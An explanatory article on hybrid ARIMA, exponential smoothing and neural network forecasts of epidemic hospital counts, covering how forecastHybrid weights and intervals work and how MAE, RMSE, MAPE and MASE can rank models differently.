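# Hybrid ARIMA, ETS and neural network forecasts of epidemics, and whether they beat single models

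## Epidemic series and the three forecasting models

Short-term epidemic forecasting estimates how many cases, hospital admissions or hospital patients a place will have over the next few days or weeks. Much of it does not model how infection spreads. Instead, the forecaster fits a general-purpose time-series model to past values of one count and extends the series. Three such models recur in this work. ARIMA is a linear model of the changes in a series. Exponential smoothing (ETS) tracks a level and a trend. Neural network autoregression (NNAR) is a small neural network whose inputs are past values. A hybrid forecast combines two or more of these models. An averaging hybrid takes a weighted average of their forecasts, while a residual hybrid uses a neural network to forecast a linear model's errors and adds the result to the linear model's forecast.

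Hospital planners are often the ones who need epidemic forecasts. *Prediction of hospital bed capacity during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how the taskforce at Ghent University hospital used ten-day forecasts of the beds needed in each type of ward during the pandemic. A planner who expects a rise can postpone elective surgery to free beds, and *Forecasting local hospital bed demand for COVID-19 using on-request simulations* proposes this use for a German online tool. In *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts*, Saha, Woo and Rennert (2026) predicted weekly admissions one to four weeks ahead for influenza, Covid-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) together, since patients with any of the three need the same beds and staff.

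Many papers recommend hybrids for forecasting epidemics. Perone (2021), in *Comparison of ARIMA, ETS, NNAR, TBATS and hybrid models*, concluded from Italian hospital counts that hybrids significantly outperformed the single models they combined. "Outperformed" can mean that a hybrid was more accurate than its worst component, its average component, or its best one. Beating the average component is already useful to a planner who cannot tell in advance which model will do best, but only beating the best component would mean that no single component could have done as well.

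### Why epidemic counts are hard to forecast

While an epidemic is spreading freely, the count tends to grow by a roughly constant percentage each day, so it doubles at regular intervals. *Microbial Primer* illustrates this with a drop of water that doubles every ten seconds in an Olympic swimming pool. The pool overflows within six minutes, but at five minutes it is only about 1.5% full. Errors in the growth rate compound in the same way. A ward with 100 patients will have 258 in two weeks if the number grows by 7% a day, and 334 if it grows by 9%. A few days of noisy counts are rarely enough to tell those two rates apart. According to *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, early data can also be too sparse to distinguish exponential growth from slower, polynomial-like growth.

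Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argued in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives, because the possible trajectories spread apart extremely fast beyond a short horizon of reliable prediction. The evidence mostly supports this. Plank, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, evaluated weekly forecasts from the winter of 2025 and found them worst when the growth rate was changing quickly. Their forecasting model extends the current trend, so it cannot anticipate a change that has not begun to show in the data. Some of their forecasts near the peaks did well, possibly because those peaks were gradual. Changes also take time to show, because confirmed cases and admissions trail infections by days to weeks, as *Toward World Models for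 Epidemiology* (2026) notes. Infections may already be falling while the count still rises.

Reported counts vary by day of the week and are often revised later. In New Zealand's Covid-19 cases from April to July 2024, *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) found significantly higher reporting rates on weekdays, especially Mondays, than at weekends. A jump from Sunday to Monday is therefore weak evidence of growth. In the 2025 data of Plank and colleagues, initial Covid-19 case counts for the latest week were regularly too low and were revised upward a week later, which biased real-time estimates downward. For Covid-19 admissions, real-time estimates were too high in most rounds, probably because of revisions that included reclassifying some admissions as unrelated to the virus. A study that tests models on the final, corrected series therefore gives them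 better data than planners had at the time.

Some causes of change lie outside the series. *EpiBeds*, a model of hospital patients in England, linked large shifts in hospital trends to policy changes, new variants and seasonal effects. In New Zealand, the 2025 winter peaks fell around the school holidays, and Plank and colleagues could not tell whether children had fewer contacts, families sought fewer tests, or fewer people were left to infect. A model whose only input is past counts can react to such events only after they have changed the counts.

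The forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use, and the horizon is the time from that origin to the date forecast. The origin can be well before the day of publication. The New Zealand report of 1 August 2025 used influenza data up to 19 July, so 13 days of its 28-day forecast had already passed. Errors in the New Zealand programme generally rose with the horizon, but errors do not always rise steadily. In a retrospective test by Saha and colleagues, the model for combined admissions missed by an average of 81 admissions at one week, 200 at two weeks, 184 at three and 156 at four.

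### ARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. In ARIMA(p,d,q), the number d says how many times the forecaster differences the series, that is, replaces each value with its change from the value before. If $w_t$ is the differenced series, the model is

$$w_t = c + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}$$

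Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the model's one-step error on day $t$. The next change is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last $p$ changes and the last $q$ errors, plus a new, unpredictable error.

As an example, an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with $c=0$, $\phi_1=0.6$ and $\theta_1=0.3$ can forecast the number of patients in a hospital. The hospital had 480 patients yesterday and has 500 today, a change of 20. Yesterday's forecast for today was 490, an error of 10. The forecast change for tomorrow is $0.6 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 10 = 15$, which gives a forecast of 515 patients. For the day after, the best guess of tomorrow's error is zero, so the forecast change is $0.6 \times 15 = 9$ and the forecast is 524. The changes keep shrinking, and the forecasts level off just below 538.

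This model therefore predicts that growth will end within days, whatever the epidemic is doing, because it uses one difference and no constant. With one difference and a constant, or with two differences, the forecasts eventually follow a straight line. Neither version keeps accelerating like an exponential unless the forecaster first takes logarithms, which turn constant percentage growth into a straight line. At a peak, the twice-differenced model forecasts too much growth, because it extends the latest slope until several days of smaller changes have flattened it.

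Most users let software choose p, d and q, usually with auto.arima(), a function in the R package *forecast* that Hyndman and Khandakar (2008) describe in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*. It sets d by repeating the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that the series needs no further differencing, until the result is insignificant. It then looks for the p and q that minimise the AIC, a measure of fit that adds a penalty for every extra coefficient. Because there are hundreds of possible models, the search starts with four simple ones, then tries close variants of the best model so far until none improves on it. According to R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series*, the current defaults are a small-sample version of the AIC, at most two differences, and p and q of at most 5. The function never combines two differences with a constant, which would make the forecasts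 follow a parabola.

For Italian patients with mild symptoms, the function selected an ARIMA(1,2,3) in Perone's study, with an additional error term from seven days earlier. Because the model differences the series twice, its long-horizon forecasts follow a straight line.

### Exponential smoothing

The simplest member of the ETS family keeps one running quantity, the level $\ell_t$, and updates it with each observation $y_t$:

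$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

Simple exponential smoothing forecasts the latest level for every future day. With $\alpha = 0.8$, today's count has a weight of 0.8 in that level, yesterday's has 0.16 and the count from two days ago has 0.032. With $\alpha = 1$, the method becomes the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. In a growing epidemic, its forecasts are too low at every horizon because the method has no trend to extend.

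Holt's linear method adds a slope $b_t$, which it updates in the same manner from the changes in the level. The forecast $h$ days ahead is $\ell_t + h b_t$. The damped version, which Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed and tested, shrinks the slope by a factor $\phi$ at each step:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\, b_t$$

For $\phi$ between 0 and 1, the forecasts approach $\ell_t + b_t\,\phi/(1-\phi)$. Gardner and McKenzie damped the trend because straight-line trends in business and economic series typically overshot the data at long horizons. They also considered $\phi$ above 1, which makes the trend exponential, and called it "probably a dangerous option" for automatic use.

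That caution is harder to justify in an epidemic. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients and the number is rising by 20 a day, or 4%. The table compares three ETS forecasts with the number of patients if the 4% daily growth continues.

| Days ahead | Simple smoothing | Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | Linear trend | Actual count at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 518 | 520 | 520 |
| 7 | 500 | 594 | 640 | 658 |
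| 14 | 500 | 639 | 780 | 866 |
| 28 | 500 | 671 | 1,060 | 1,499 |

The damped and linear trends give almost the same forecast one day ahead, but four weeks ahead both are far too low, the damped trend by more than 800 patients. If growth stops after a week, however, the damped trend may well be the closest of all the versions. The most accurate version therefore depends on the phase of the epidemic used for the test.

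The R function ets() fits every suitable combination of error, trend and seasonal pattern and selects the one with the lowest AIC or a related criterion. By default it leaves out multiplicative trends, which grow by a percentage. OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* also omits them, because they tend to forecast poorly. Forecasters can restore some curvature by transforming the data first, commonly with a Box–Cox transformation, a family of power transformations that includes the logarithm. Perone applied it before fitting ETS, and the model selected for patients with mild symptoms had a damped trend and no seasonal pattern.

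ETS and ARIMA are closely related. Simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as an ARIMA(0,1,1), Holt's linear method the same as an ARIMA(0,2,2), and the damped trend method the same as an ARIMA(1,1,2), with some restrictions on the coefficients. Hyndman and Khandakar point out that every linear exponential smoothing model is a special case of ARIMA. The nonlinear ones have no ARIMA counterpart. A hybrid of ARIMA and ETS may therefore combine two forecasts that differ only slightly.

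Hybrids often include a fourth model, TBATS, which combines exponential smoothing with a Box–Cox transformation, autocorrelated (ARMA) errors and trigonometric terms for seasonality. It can represent several cycles at once, such as weekly and yearly ones.

### Neural network autoregression

NNAR replaces ARIMA's weighted sum with a small network. For daily data with a weekly cycle, NNAR(p,P,k) has as its inputs the last p values and the values from 7, 14 and so on up to 7P days back. It has one hidden layer of k nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through an S-shaped function $g$ that flattens at both ends. The output is a weighted sum of the nodes plus one more bias:

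$$\hat y_{t+1} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\, g\Big(a_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\, x_i\Big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs. Without the hidden layer this would be an ordinary linear regression on past values.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the one-step errors. Different starting weights produce different networks, so the R function nnetar() trains 20 networks by default and averages their forecasts. An NNAR forecast is therefore already an average before it becomes part of a hybrid. The function takes p from the linear autoregression with the best AIC, sets P to 1 and makes k about half the number of inputs. It does not check whether the network forecasts better than the linear autoregression, or whether fewer nodes would be enough.

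For patients with mild symptoms, Perone obtained an NNAR(7,1,4). The value from one week back is already among the last seven values, so the network has seven distinct inputs. Connecting these to four nodes takes 28 weights, the nodes have 4 biases, the links to the output need 4 more weights, and the output has 1 bias, for a total of 37 parameters. The same calculation gives 41 for the network with eight inputs and four nodes that Hyndman fitted to Canadian lynx counts in *Prediction intervals for NNETAR models*, which matches the software's output.

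Perone had 236 daily values. The first seven can serve only as inputs, which leaves 229 examples to train the network on, or about six per weight. That ratio overstates the amount of independent data, because neighbouring examples share six of their seven inputs. The ARIMA model for the same series has 5 coefficients, and the ETS model has 3 smoothing parameters and 2 starting values. More important, the 236 days contain one complete wave and the start of another, so a network that fits them closely has fitted only one epidemic peak.

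If the last week of a growing epidemic resembles a week in the training data, the network's forecast will resemble whatever followed that week, which could include a peak. NNAR is the only one of the three models that can produce a turning point in this way, though with a single past wave, the forecast relies on the second wave following the same course as the first. When current values rise above the range of the training data, the nodes approach the flat ends of their curves and the forecast levels off. It can never exceed $b$ plus the sum of the positive $v_j$, however fast the epidemic is growing.

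Autoregressive networks have also failed in less predictable ways. Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed earlier work in which training often failed to converge or stopped at a poor solution, and some networks that fitted the estimation data well did badly on new data. One comparison found that networks estimated without constraints tended to produce explosive forecasts. In their own simulations, Thielbar and Dickey used about the smallest network possible, with one lag, one hidden node and a direct linear link from input to output. They generated series of 1,000 values from it and tried to recover its parameters, but estimation often failed to converge even when it started from the true values. Their network differs from the standard R version, which has no direct link, but Perone fitted a network with many more weights to less than a quarter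 as many values.

After the first day, nnetar() uses its own earlier forecasts as inputs. With seven lags, the forecast for day 2 uses six observed values and one forecast, and from day 8 onward the inputs are all forecasts. No formula exists for the uncertainty that builds up, but the software can simulate it by repeating the forecast a thousand times with random errors added at each step. It does this only on request.

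### Fitted errors and forecast errors

A fitted error is measured on data used to estimate the model, while a forecast error is measured on data that played no part in estimating, choosing or weighting it. The two are easy to confuse because the fitted values that R reports for all three models look like forecasts. The fitted value for 10 May uses the actual counts up to 9 May, but its coefficients are estimated from the whole series, including 10 May and the months after it. Adding weights to a network will usually reduce fitted errors whether or not the extra pattern is real. The AIC includes a penalty for extra coefficients when the software chooses among versions of ARIMA or of ETS, but a table comparing their fitted errors with those of NNAR includes no such penalty for any of the models.

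Fitted errors are also one-step errors, since the model restarts from the true count every day. Suppose the number of patients grows by 4% a day from 500 and a model predicts 3%. Its forecast for the first day is too low by 5 patients, about 1%. If the forecast isn't updated, it is too low by 110 on day 14, about 13%. Gardner and McKenzie found a similar pattern in real forecast errors on 1,001 series. The damped trend had a mean percentage error of 8.3 against 8.7 for the linear trend at one step ahead, and 21.7 against 24.8 at 18 steps. A one-day comparison, even on data not used for fitting, therefore tells a planner little about which model to use for the beds needed the week after next.

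The obvious remedy is to hold back the end of the series. Hyndman and Khandakar say that measures such as the mean squared error can properly select a model only on held-out data, but that there are often too few held-out errors to support a reliable conclusion, so they usually prefer a penalised measure of fit. The problem is severe in epidemic series. Two weeks held back from a single wave provide 14 daily errors, all from the same phase of the epidemic, and a forecast that is too low on day 10 will nearly always be too low on day 11.

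## Two ways of combining the models

A forecaster who has fitted ARIMA, ETS and NNAR to the same series can combine them in parallel, as an averaging hybrid, or in sequence, as a residual hybrid. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey explain in *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids* that averaging several models that do the same job reduces the risk of relying on an unsuitable one, while the sequential method gives each model a part of the job that the other cannot do.

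The names vary between papers. *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting* (2022) uses "ensemble" for a weighted average and "hybrid" for the sequential method, yet the R package forecastHybrid produces only averages. "Hybrid" can also mean a different method that joins a neural network to a model of disease transmission, as in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

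### Averaging hybrids

Averaging an ARIMA forecast with an exponential smoothing forecast is one of the oldest ideas in this field. According to Clements (2017), Barnard did it in 1963 for the monthly number of miles flown by the world's airline passengers, using a Box–Jenkins model, the type now known as ARIMA. One month ahead, the average had a smaller error variance than either forecast alone. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, also worked with airline passenger data, but they replaced the simple average with weights derived from each method's past errors. For two unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors, the weight on the first that minimises the expected squared error is

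$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the two error variances. A method whose errors have a standard deviation of 50 patients therefore gets four times the weight of one with 100. If the errors are correlated, the best weights also depend on the correlation, which is hard to estimate from a short series.

In the founding paper on forecast combination, Bates and Granger argued against discarding the worse of two forecasts, because it nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may use variables that the other forecast ignores, or it may assume a different form of relationship between the same variables. They warned that the second kind of difference does not necessarily make the combination better than the better of the two forecasts. ARIMA, ETS and NNAR models in a hybrid can differ only in this second way, because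 all three use the same past counts. The paper therefore gives these hybrids less support than a bare citation might suggest.

The package forecastHybrid now automates much of the calculation. Its command hybridModel() fits the component models and computes the weights. According to the version history at R-universe (2026), the package first appeared in April 2016, and the current version, 5.1.21, dates from January 2026. By default it combines six models: ARIMA, ETS, NNAR, TBATS, the Theta model, and a model that removes the seasonal pattern and then applies ETS to the rest, unless the user asks for ARIMA. The Theta model is closely related to simple exponential smoothing with a trend line added. By default, then, all but ARIMA and NNAR are forms of exponential smoothing, and with equal weights these four models make up two thirds of the average. Users who want only ARIMA, ETS and NNAR have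 to specify them.

The package also drops models that do not suit the data. According to its manual, *Convenient Functions for Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (Shaub and Ellis, 2026), it drops NNAR when there are fewer than two full seasons of data and ETS when the seasonal cycle is longer than 24 observations. A yearly cycle in weekly counts is 52 observations long, so if a user declares that cycle and asks for ARIMA, ETS and NNAR with 18 months of data, the package keeps only ARIMA.

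### Choosing the weights

If component $k$ forecasts $\hat y_k$, the averaging hybrid forecasts

$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \hat y_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

With equal weights, $w_k = 1/K$. The package's two other schemes both use the formula

$$w_k = \frac{1/e_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/e_j}$$

and differ only in the error $e_k$. One uses the fitted error, and the other uses a cross-validated error, which comes from forecasts made at earlier points in the series. Users can measure the error by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large misses extra influence, or by the mean absolute error (MAE). For fitted errors they can also choose the MASE, which divides the MAE by the average error of a naive forecast.

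Suppose that ARIMA forecasts 900 patients, ETS 1,000 and NNAR 1,250, and that their RMSEs are 50, 100 and 100. The inverse errors are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The hybrid forecast is $0.5 \times 900 + 0.25 \times 1{,}000 + 0.25 \times 1{,}250 = 1{,}012.5$. The table also includes equal weights and the rule for uncorrelated errors, which uses the inverse of the squared RMSE.

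| | Forecast | RMSE | Equal weight | Inverse-RMSE weight | Inverse-squared-RMSE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 900 | 50 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| ETS | 1,000 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| NNAR | 1,250 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Hybrid | | | 1,050 | 1,012.5 | 975 |

The choice of scheme changes the forecast by up to 75 patients here because the components' forecasts differ so much. If they had been 990, 1,000 and 1,010, the three hybrids would have been within 5 patients of one another. None of the schemes adjusts for components that make the same mistakes, so two nearly identical models, such as an ARIMA and an ETS model that extend the same trend, each count in full.

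#### Why fitted errors mislead

Inverse-error weights are only as good as the errors behind them, and the package's own guide contains an example of how badly fitted errors can serve. In R-universe's *Using the “forecastHybrid” package*, the series is 18 independent random numbers, so past values hold no information about the next one. ARIMA handles this correctly. The software selects an ARIMA(0,0,0) with a mean of zero, which forecasts zero every time. The guide then fits five models and weights them by the inverse of their fitted MASE:

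| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.168 |
| ETS | 0.168 |
| NNAR | 0.314 |
| Seasonal decomposition with ETS | 0.183 |
| TBATS | 0.168 |

NNAR gets almost twice the weight of ARIMA. The weights are proportional to the inverse errors, so NNAR's fitted error must be about 46% smaller than ARIMA's. The guide reports a fitted MASE of 0.738 for ARIMA, which implies about 0.395 for NNAR. All of that advantage comes from fitting noise. It would disappear on the next random number, where the network would probably do worse than a constant forecast of zero. If the hybrid contained only ARIMA, ETS and NNAR, the same errors would give NNAR a weight of 0.48.

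A model that fits every past value exactly has zero fitted error, so the formula would give it infinite weight. The developers added a fix for this in September 2016. When a user selects fitted-error weights, the software now warns that they are "not recommended for accuracy" and may be removed from future versions, though they were still available in the January 2026 release. These weights shift a hybrid's weight towards whichever component overfits most, which in a short epidemic series is likely to be NNAR.

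#### Cross-validated weights

Cross-validation replaces fitted errors with forecast errors. The package fits each model to the first part of the series, 84 observations by default, and forecasts the values that follow. It then moves the forecast origin forward and repeats this until the data run out. Shaub and Ellis describe two ways of moving the origin. In the first, the training data grow by one observation at a time, which produces many overlapping forecasts. In the second, a window of fixed length moves forward by the whole horizon, which is faster but gives fewer and less stable errors. The manual is inconsistent about which of these the "rolling" setting turns on, so readers can't tell which method a paper used if it reports only the setting.

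For a series as long as Perone's 236 days, the first method would produce 146 errors at a seven-day horizon and the second would produce 21. Neither would produce any from the first peak, because the initial 84 days extend past it. Models that did well during the decline, the quiet summer and the start of the second wave would therefore get larger weights. A hospital with fewer than 84 days of data could not use the default settings.

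By default, the weights depend on errors at only one horizon, equal to the length of the seasonal cycle. For daily data, this is seven days with a weekly cycle but one day if the user has declared no cycle. Errors one day ahead are a poor basis for weighting a two-week forecast. The default cross-validation also ignores any settings the user has chosen for individual models, so the weights can be based on slightly different models from those in the final hybrid.

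The guide nevertheless calls cross-validation the methodologically sound way to set weights, which is fair because the weights then at least depend on forecasting performance. Equal weights remain the default, and Shaub and Ellis describe them as robust and often better than giving more weight to models with smaller fitted errors. Equal weights also need no estimation, which is an advantage when the only evidence for different weights is a single wave.

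### Prediction intervals from the extremes

Averaging the components' forecasts does not produce a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. By default, the package takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit of any component at each horizon. Suppose that the three forecasts in the example have these 95% intervals:

| | Forecast | Lower limit | Upper limit |
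|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 900 | 800 | 1,000 |
| ETS | 1,000 | 850 | 1,150 |
| NNAR | 1,250 | 1,150 | 1,350 |
| Hybrid, extreme limits | 1,050 | 800 | 1,350 |
| Hybrid, average limits | 1,050 | 933 | 1,167 |

The default interval contains the outcome whenever any component's interval does. The hybrid's intervals therefore always cover at least as many outcomes as any component's, because they are wider. This coverage is not evidence that the hybrid is more accurate, even if a study reports it as a success. The developers call the intervals conservative, but they can still miss the outcome. If all three models extend a rising trend past the peak, the outcome may fall below all three lower limits, and so below the hybrid's.

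Since May 2018, users have been able to average the limits instead. Shaub, in *Hybrid forecast*, notes that this average ignores the weights on the point forecasts. In the example, a user who gave ARIMA a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each would get a forecast of 922.5 patients, below the interval's lower limit of 933. The default intervals also have no statistical guarantee of efficiency. Until December 2016, the package computed no interval for NNAR, so the intervals for a hybrid with NNAR did not include the network's uncertainty.

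### Residual hybrids

The sequential method comes from Zhang (2003), in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*. It assumes that each value is the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part, $y_t = L_t + N_t$, and it forecasts them separately:

1. Fit an ARIMA model to the series. Its one-step fitted values $\hat L_t$ are the estimates of the linear part.
2. Subtract them from the data to get the residuals, $r_t = y_t - \hat L_t$.
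3. Train a neural network to predict each residual from the $q$ before it, $\hat r_t = f(r_{t-1}, \dots, r_{t-q})$.
4. Forecast the next value with both models and add the results, $\hat y_{t+1} = \hat L_{t+1} + \hat r_{t+1}$.

In the earlier example of a hospital with 500 patients, an ARIMA(1,1,1) model forecast 515 for tomorrow. If the network predicts that this forecast will be 8 too low, the residual hybrid forecasts 523. An averaging hybrid's forecast always falls between the lowest and highest forecasts of its component models. A residual hybrid is not limited in this way, because the network can raise or lower the linear forecast by any amount it can output.

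Some residual hybrids in epidemiology differ from Zhang's. *Epicasting* (2022) includes three, all with ARIMA as the first stage. The second stage is an ordinary neural network in one, an autoregressive neural network in another, and a wavelet-based version of ARIMA, which has no neural network, in the third.

#### The two assumptions

Zhang's method assumes that the linear and nonlinear parts add. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey point out that they might multiply instead, which is a realistic worry in an epidemic. If a linear model's errors are about 2% of the count, they will be about 10 patients when the hospital has 500 and 40 when it has 2,000. A network trained on the smaller errors cannot scale its correction to the larger ones, because its inputs do not include the number of patients. Taking logarithms before the first step would help, since parts that add on a logarithmic scale multiply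 on the original one. *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data using a new ARIMA-ANN hybrid* (2018) describes another solution, which Khashei and Bijari proposed. They gave the network the original data and the ARIMA forecast as well as the residuals, and used its output as the final forecast, so the method does not need to assume that the parts add.

The method also assumes that the residuals contain a pattern the network can learn. A well-chosen ARIMA model leaves little correlation between one residual and the next, but the residuals can still be related in a nonlinear way. For instance, the model might forecast too low after any large miss, whether the missed forecast was too high or too low. Unlike a linear model, a network could learn this pattern. If no such pattern exists, the network can only fit noise.

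Even a real improvement over ARIMA does not prove that the series is nonlinear. Suppose the ARIMA model has no weekly term and the hospital discharges few patients at weekends. The residuals will then have a weekly pattern, which a network with seven lags can learn. A seasonal ARIMA model could capture the same pattern with one or two extra coefficients. A fair test of a residual hybrid therefore needs a linear model specified as carefully as the hybrid.

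#### How the correction can make a forecast worse

Without the network, the implicit forecast of the next residual is zero. The hybrid improves on the linear model for a given day only if $\hat r$ is closer to the true residual than zero is. In the example, if 530 patients are in hospital tomorrow, the correction of 8 reduces the error from 15 to 7. If there are 516, it increases the error from 1 to 7. Over many forecasts,

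$$\text{MSE}_{\text{hybrid}} = \text{MSE}_{\text{linear}} + E(\hat r^2) - 2E(r\hat r)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, the square of the RMSE, and $E$ denotes an average over forecasts. The second term is the cost of making corrections at all, and the third is the benefit from corrections that match the true residuals. When the corrections are unrelated to the residuals and average zero, there is no benefit, so the hybrid must be worse. For example, if the linear model has an RMSE of 50 patients and the network adds unrelated corrections with an RMSE of 20, the hybrid's RMSE is about 54.

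Taskaya-Temizel and Casey found that a hybrid did worse than its linear autoregression alone on US retail data. This happened because the autoregression's residuals looked random, and the neural network's predictions of them were less accurate than predicting zero every time.

The problem would rarely show up in the fitted errors. A network that outputs zero leaves ARIMA's fit unchanged, so training that reduces the squared residuals will almost always make the hybrid's fitted error smaller than ARIMA's. This happens even when the residuals are random, for the same reason that NNAR appeared to do so well on the 18 random numbers.

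The correction also becomes less reliable at longer horizons because, like NNAR, the network has to use its own predictions as inputs after the first day. A hybrid that improves the forecast for the next day may therefore do little to improve the forecast for two weeks ahead, or may make it worse.

A residual hybrid is harder to compare with its components than an average is. Its network forecasts the linear model's errors rather than patient numbers, so only the linear model's forecasts can be compared directly with the hybrid's. To show that the hybrid beats any single model, researchers also have to train a separate network on the original series and include it in the comparison.

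## What MAE, RMSE, MAPE and MASE measure

Once a hybrid and the single models have made their forecasts, researchers have to reduce each model's errors to one number before they can rank the models. Perone used four such numbers, all of them common in forecasting papers. With $y_i$ for the outcome, $e_i$ for the error (the outcome minus the forecast) and $n$ for the number of forecasts, they are

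$$\text{MAE} = \frac{|e_1| + \dots + |e_n|}{n} \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + \dots + e_n^2}{n}}$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\left(\frac{|e_1|}{y_1} + \dots + \frac{|e_n|}{y_n}\right) \qquad \text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{Q}$$

where $Q$ is the average absolute error of a naive forecast on the training data. MAE and RMSE are numbers of patients, MAPE is a percentage and MASE has no unit.

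One large error can raise RMSE more than MAE. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023) show this in *Error measures* with a constant forecast of 11 for ten months of demand that alternates between 10 and 12. Both MAE and RMSE are 1. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10, MAE rises to 1.8 and RMSE to 3. In an epidemic series, a backlog of cases reported on one day could have the same effect.

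### The forecast each measure rewards

Kolassa (2020) argued in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* that even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of every possible outcome would have no single best forecast, because each measure is lowest on average for a different summary of those probabilities.

The best forecast for MAE is the median. Raising a forecast by one patient adds one to the error if the outcome is lower and removes one if it is higher, so the expected error is lowest where the two are equally likely. The best forecast for RMSE is the mean, which a few very high outcomes can pull well above the median. MAPE weights each absolute error by $1/y$, where $y$ is the outcome, so errors on low outcomes count more and the best forecast lies below the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that if the outcome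 has density $f(y)$, the best forecast for MAPE is the median of a density proportional to $f(y)/y$.

A lognormal outcome, whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, shows how far apart these forecasts can be. It is a reasonable model for an epidemic a few weeks ahead, because errors in the growth rate compound. Suppose the outcome $y$, in thousands of patients, has a median of 1 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$. The best forecast for MAE is the median, 1, and the best for RMSE is the mean, $e^{\sigma^2/2} = e^{0.125} = 1.13$. Dividing the density by $y$ and rescaling it gives another lognormal, whose median is $e^{-\sigma^2}$ times the original, so the best forecast for MAPE is $e^{-0.25} = 0.78$. The table gives the expected score of each forecast.

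| Forecast | Expected MAE | Expected RMSE | Expected MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 38.3% |
| 1.00 (median) | 0.434 | 0.618 | 43.4% |
| 1.13 (mean) | 0.447 | 0.604 | 50.5% |

Each of the three forecasts scores best on one measure, although all three are based on the same perfect knowledge. A hospital that prepared 780 beds because that forecast had the lowest MAPE would run short 69% of the time.

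The gaps between the best forecasts depend on how uncertain the outcome is. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the three best forecasts are 0.99, 1.00 and 1.005, so the choice of target hardly matters for the next day's patient count. It matters for forecasts several weeks ahead, where the way a model handles the data can decide its rank. A model fitted to logarithms and transformed back normally forecasts the median, while one fitted to the raw counts by least squares estimates the mean. The first has an advantage on MAE and the second on RMSE, even if both models capture the same information about the epidemic.

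Gneiting simulated an extreme case with 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the prices and forecast the true mean every day. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, and a far lower MAPE. The informed forecaster did better only on squared error. When the informed forecaster switched from the mean to the median, the MAE fell to 0.86. Gneiting concluded that whoever requests forecasts should either announce the measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean. Researchers who propose a new method do not always follow this advice. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, describe comparisons by MAE in which the proposed method was trained to minimise absolute error and its competitors were trained on squared error.

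Planners who add up forecasts that minimise MAPE may not get the forecast that minimises MAPE for the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two independent series that have the same skewed distribution, each with a mean of 2. The best forecast of each series for MAPE is 0.693, and these add up to 1.386, but the best forecast of the total is 2.674. If the series were a hospital's two wards, the ward forecasts would add up to about half the hospital forecast. Mean forecasts always add up to the mean forecast of the total, which is 4 in this case.

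### A case of conflicting ranks

Suppose the patient counts on four dates are 100, 200, 400 and 800. Model A misses by 30 each time. Model B misses by 5, 10, 20 and 80. For MASE, assume the naive forecast had an average error of 50 on the training data.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30 | 28.75 | B |
| RMSE | 30 | 41.6 | A |
| MAPE | 14.1% | 6.25% | B |
| MASE | 0.6 | 0.575 | B |

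Model B is much more accurate when patient numbers are low. This gives it a much lower MAPE, because a miss of 30 out of 100 patients adds as much to MAPE as a miss of 240 out of 800. Its RMSE is higher than model A's because of the last date, which accounts for 92% of model B's total squared error. A hospital that keeps 50 spare beds would have had enough on all four dates with model A, but would have been 30 beds short at the highest count with model B if that forecast was too low.

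B wins on two of the first three measures. Adding MASE makes this three of four but provides no new information. On a single series, MASE is MAE divided by a constant, so the two always rank models in the same order. In the Italian study, dividing each model's MAE by its MASE gives about 1,844 for patients with mild symptoms and about 254 for intensive care. Perone includes both measures when counting the hybrids' wins, and so counts every MAE comparison twice.

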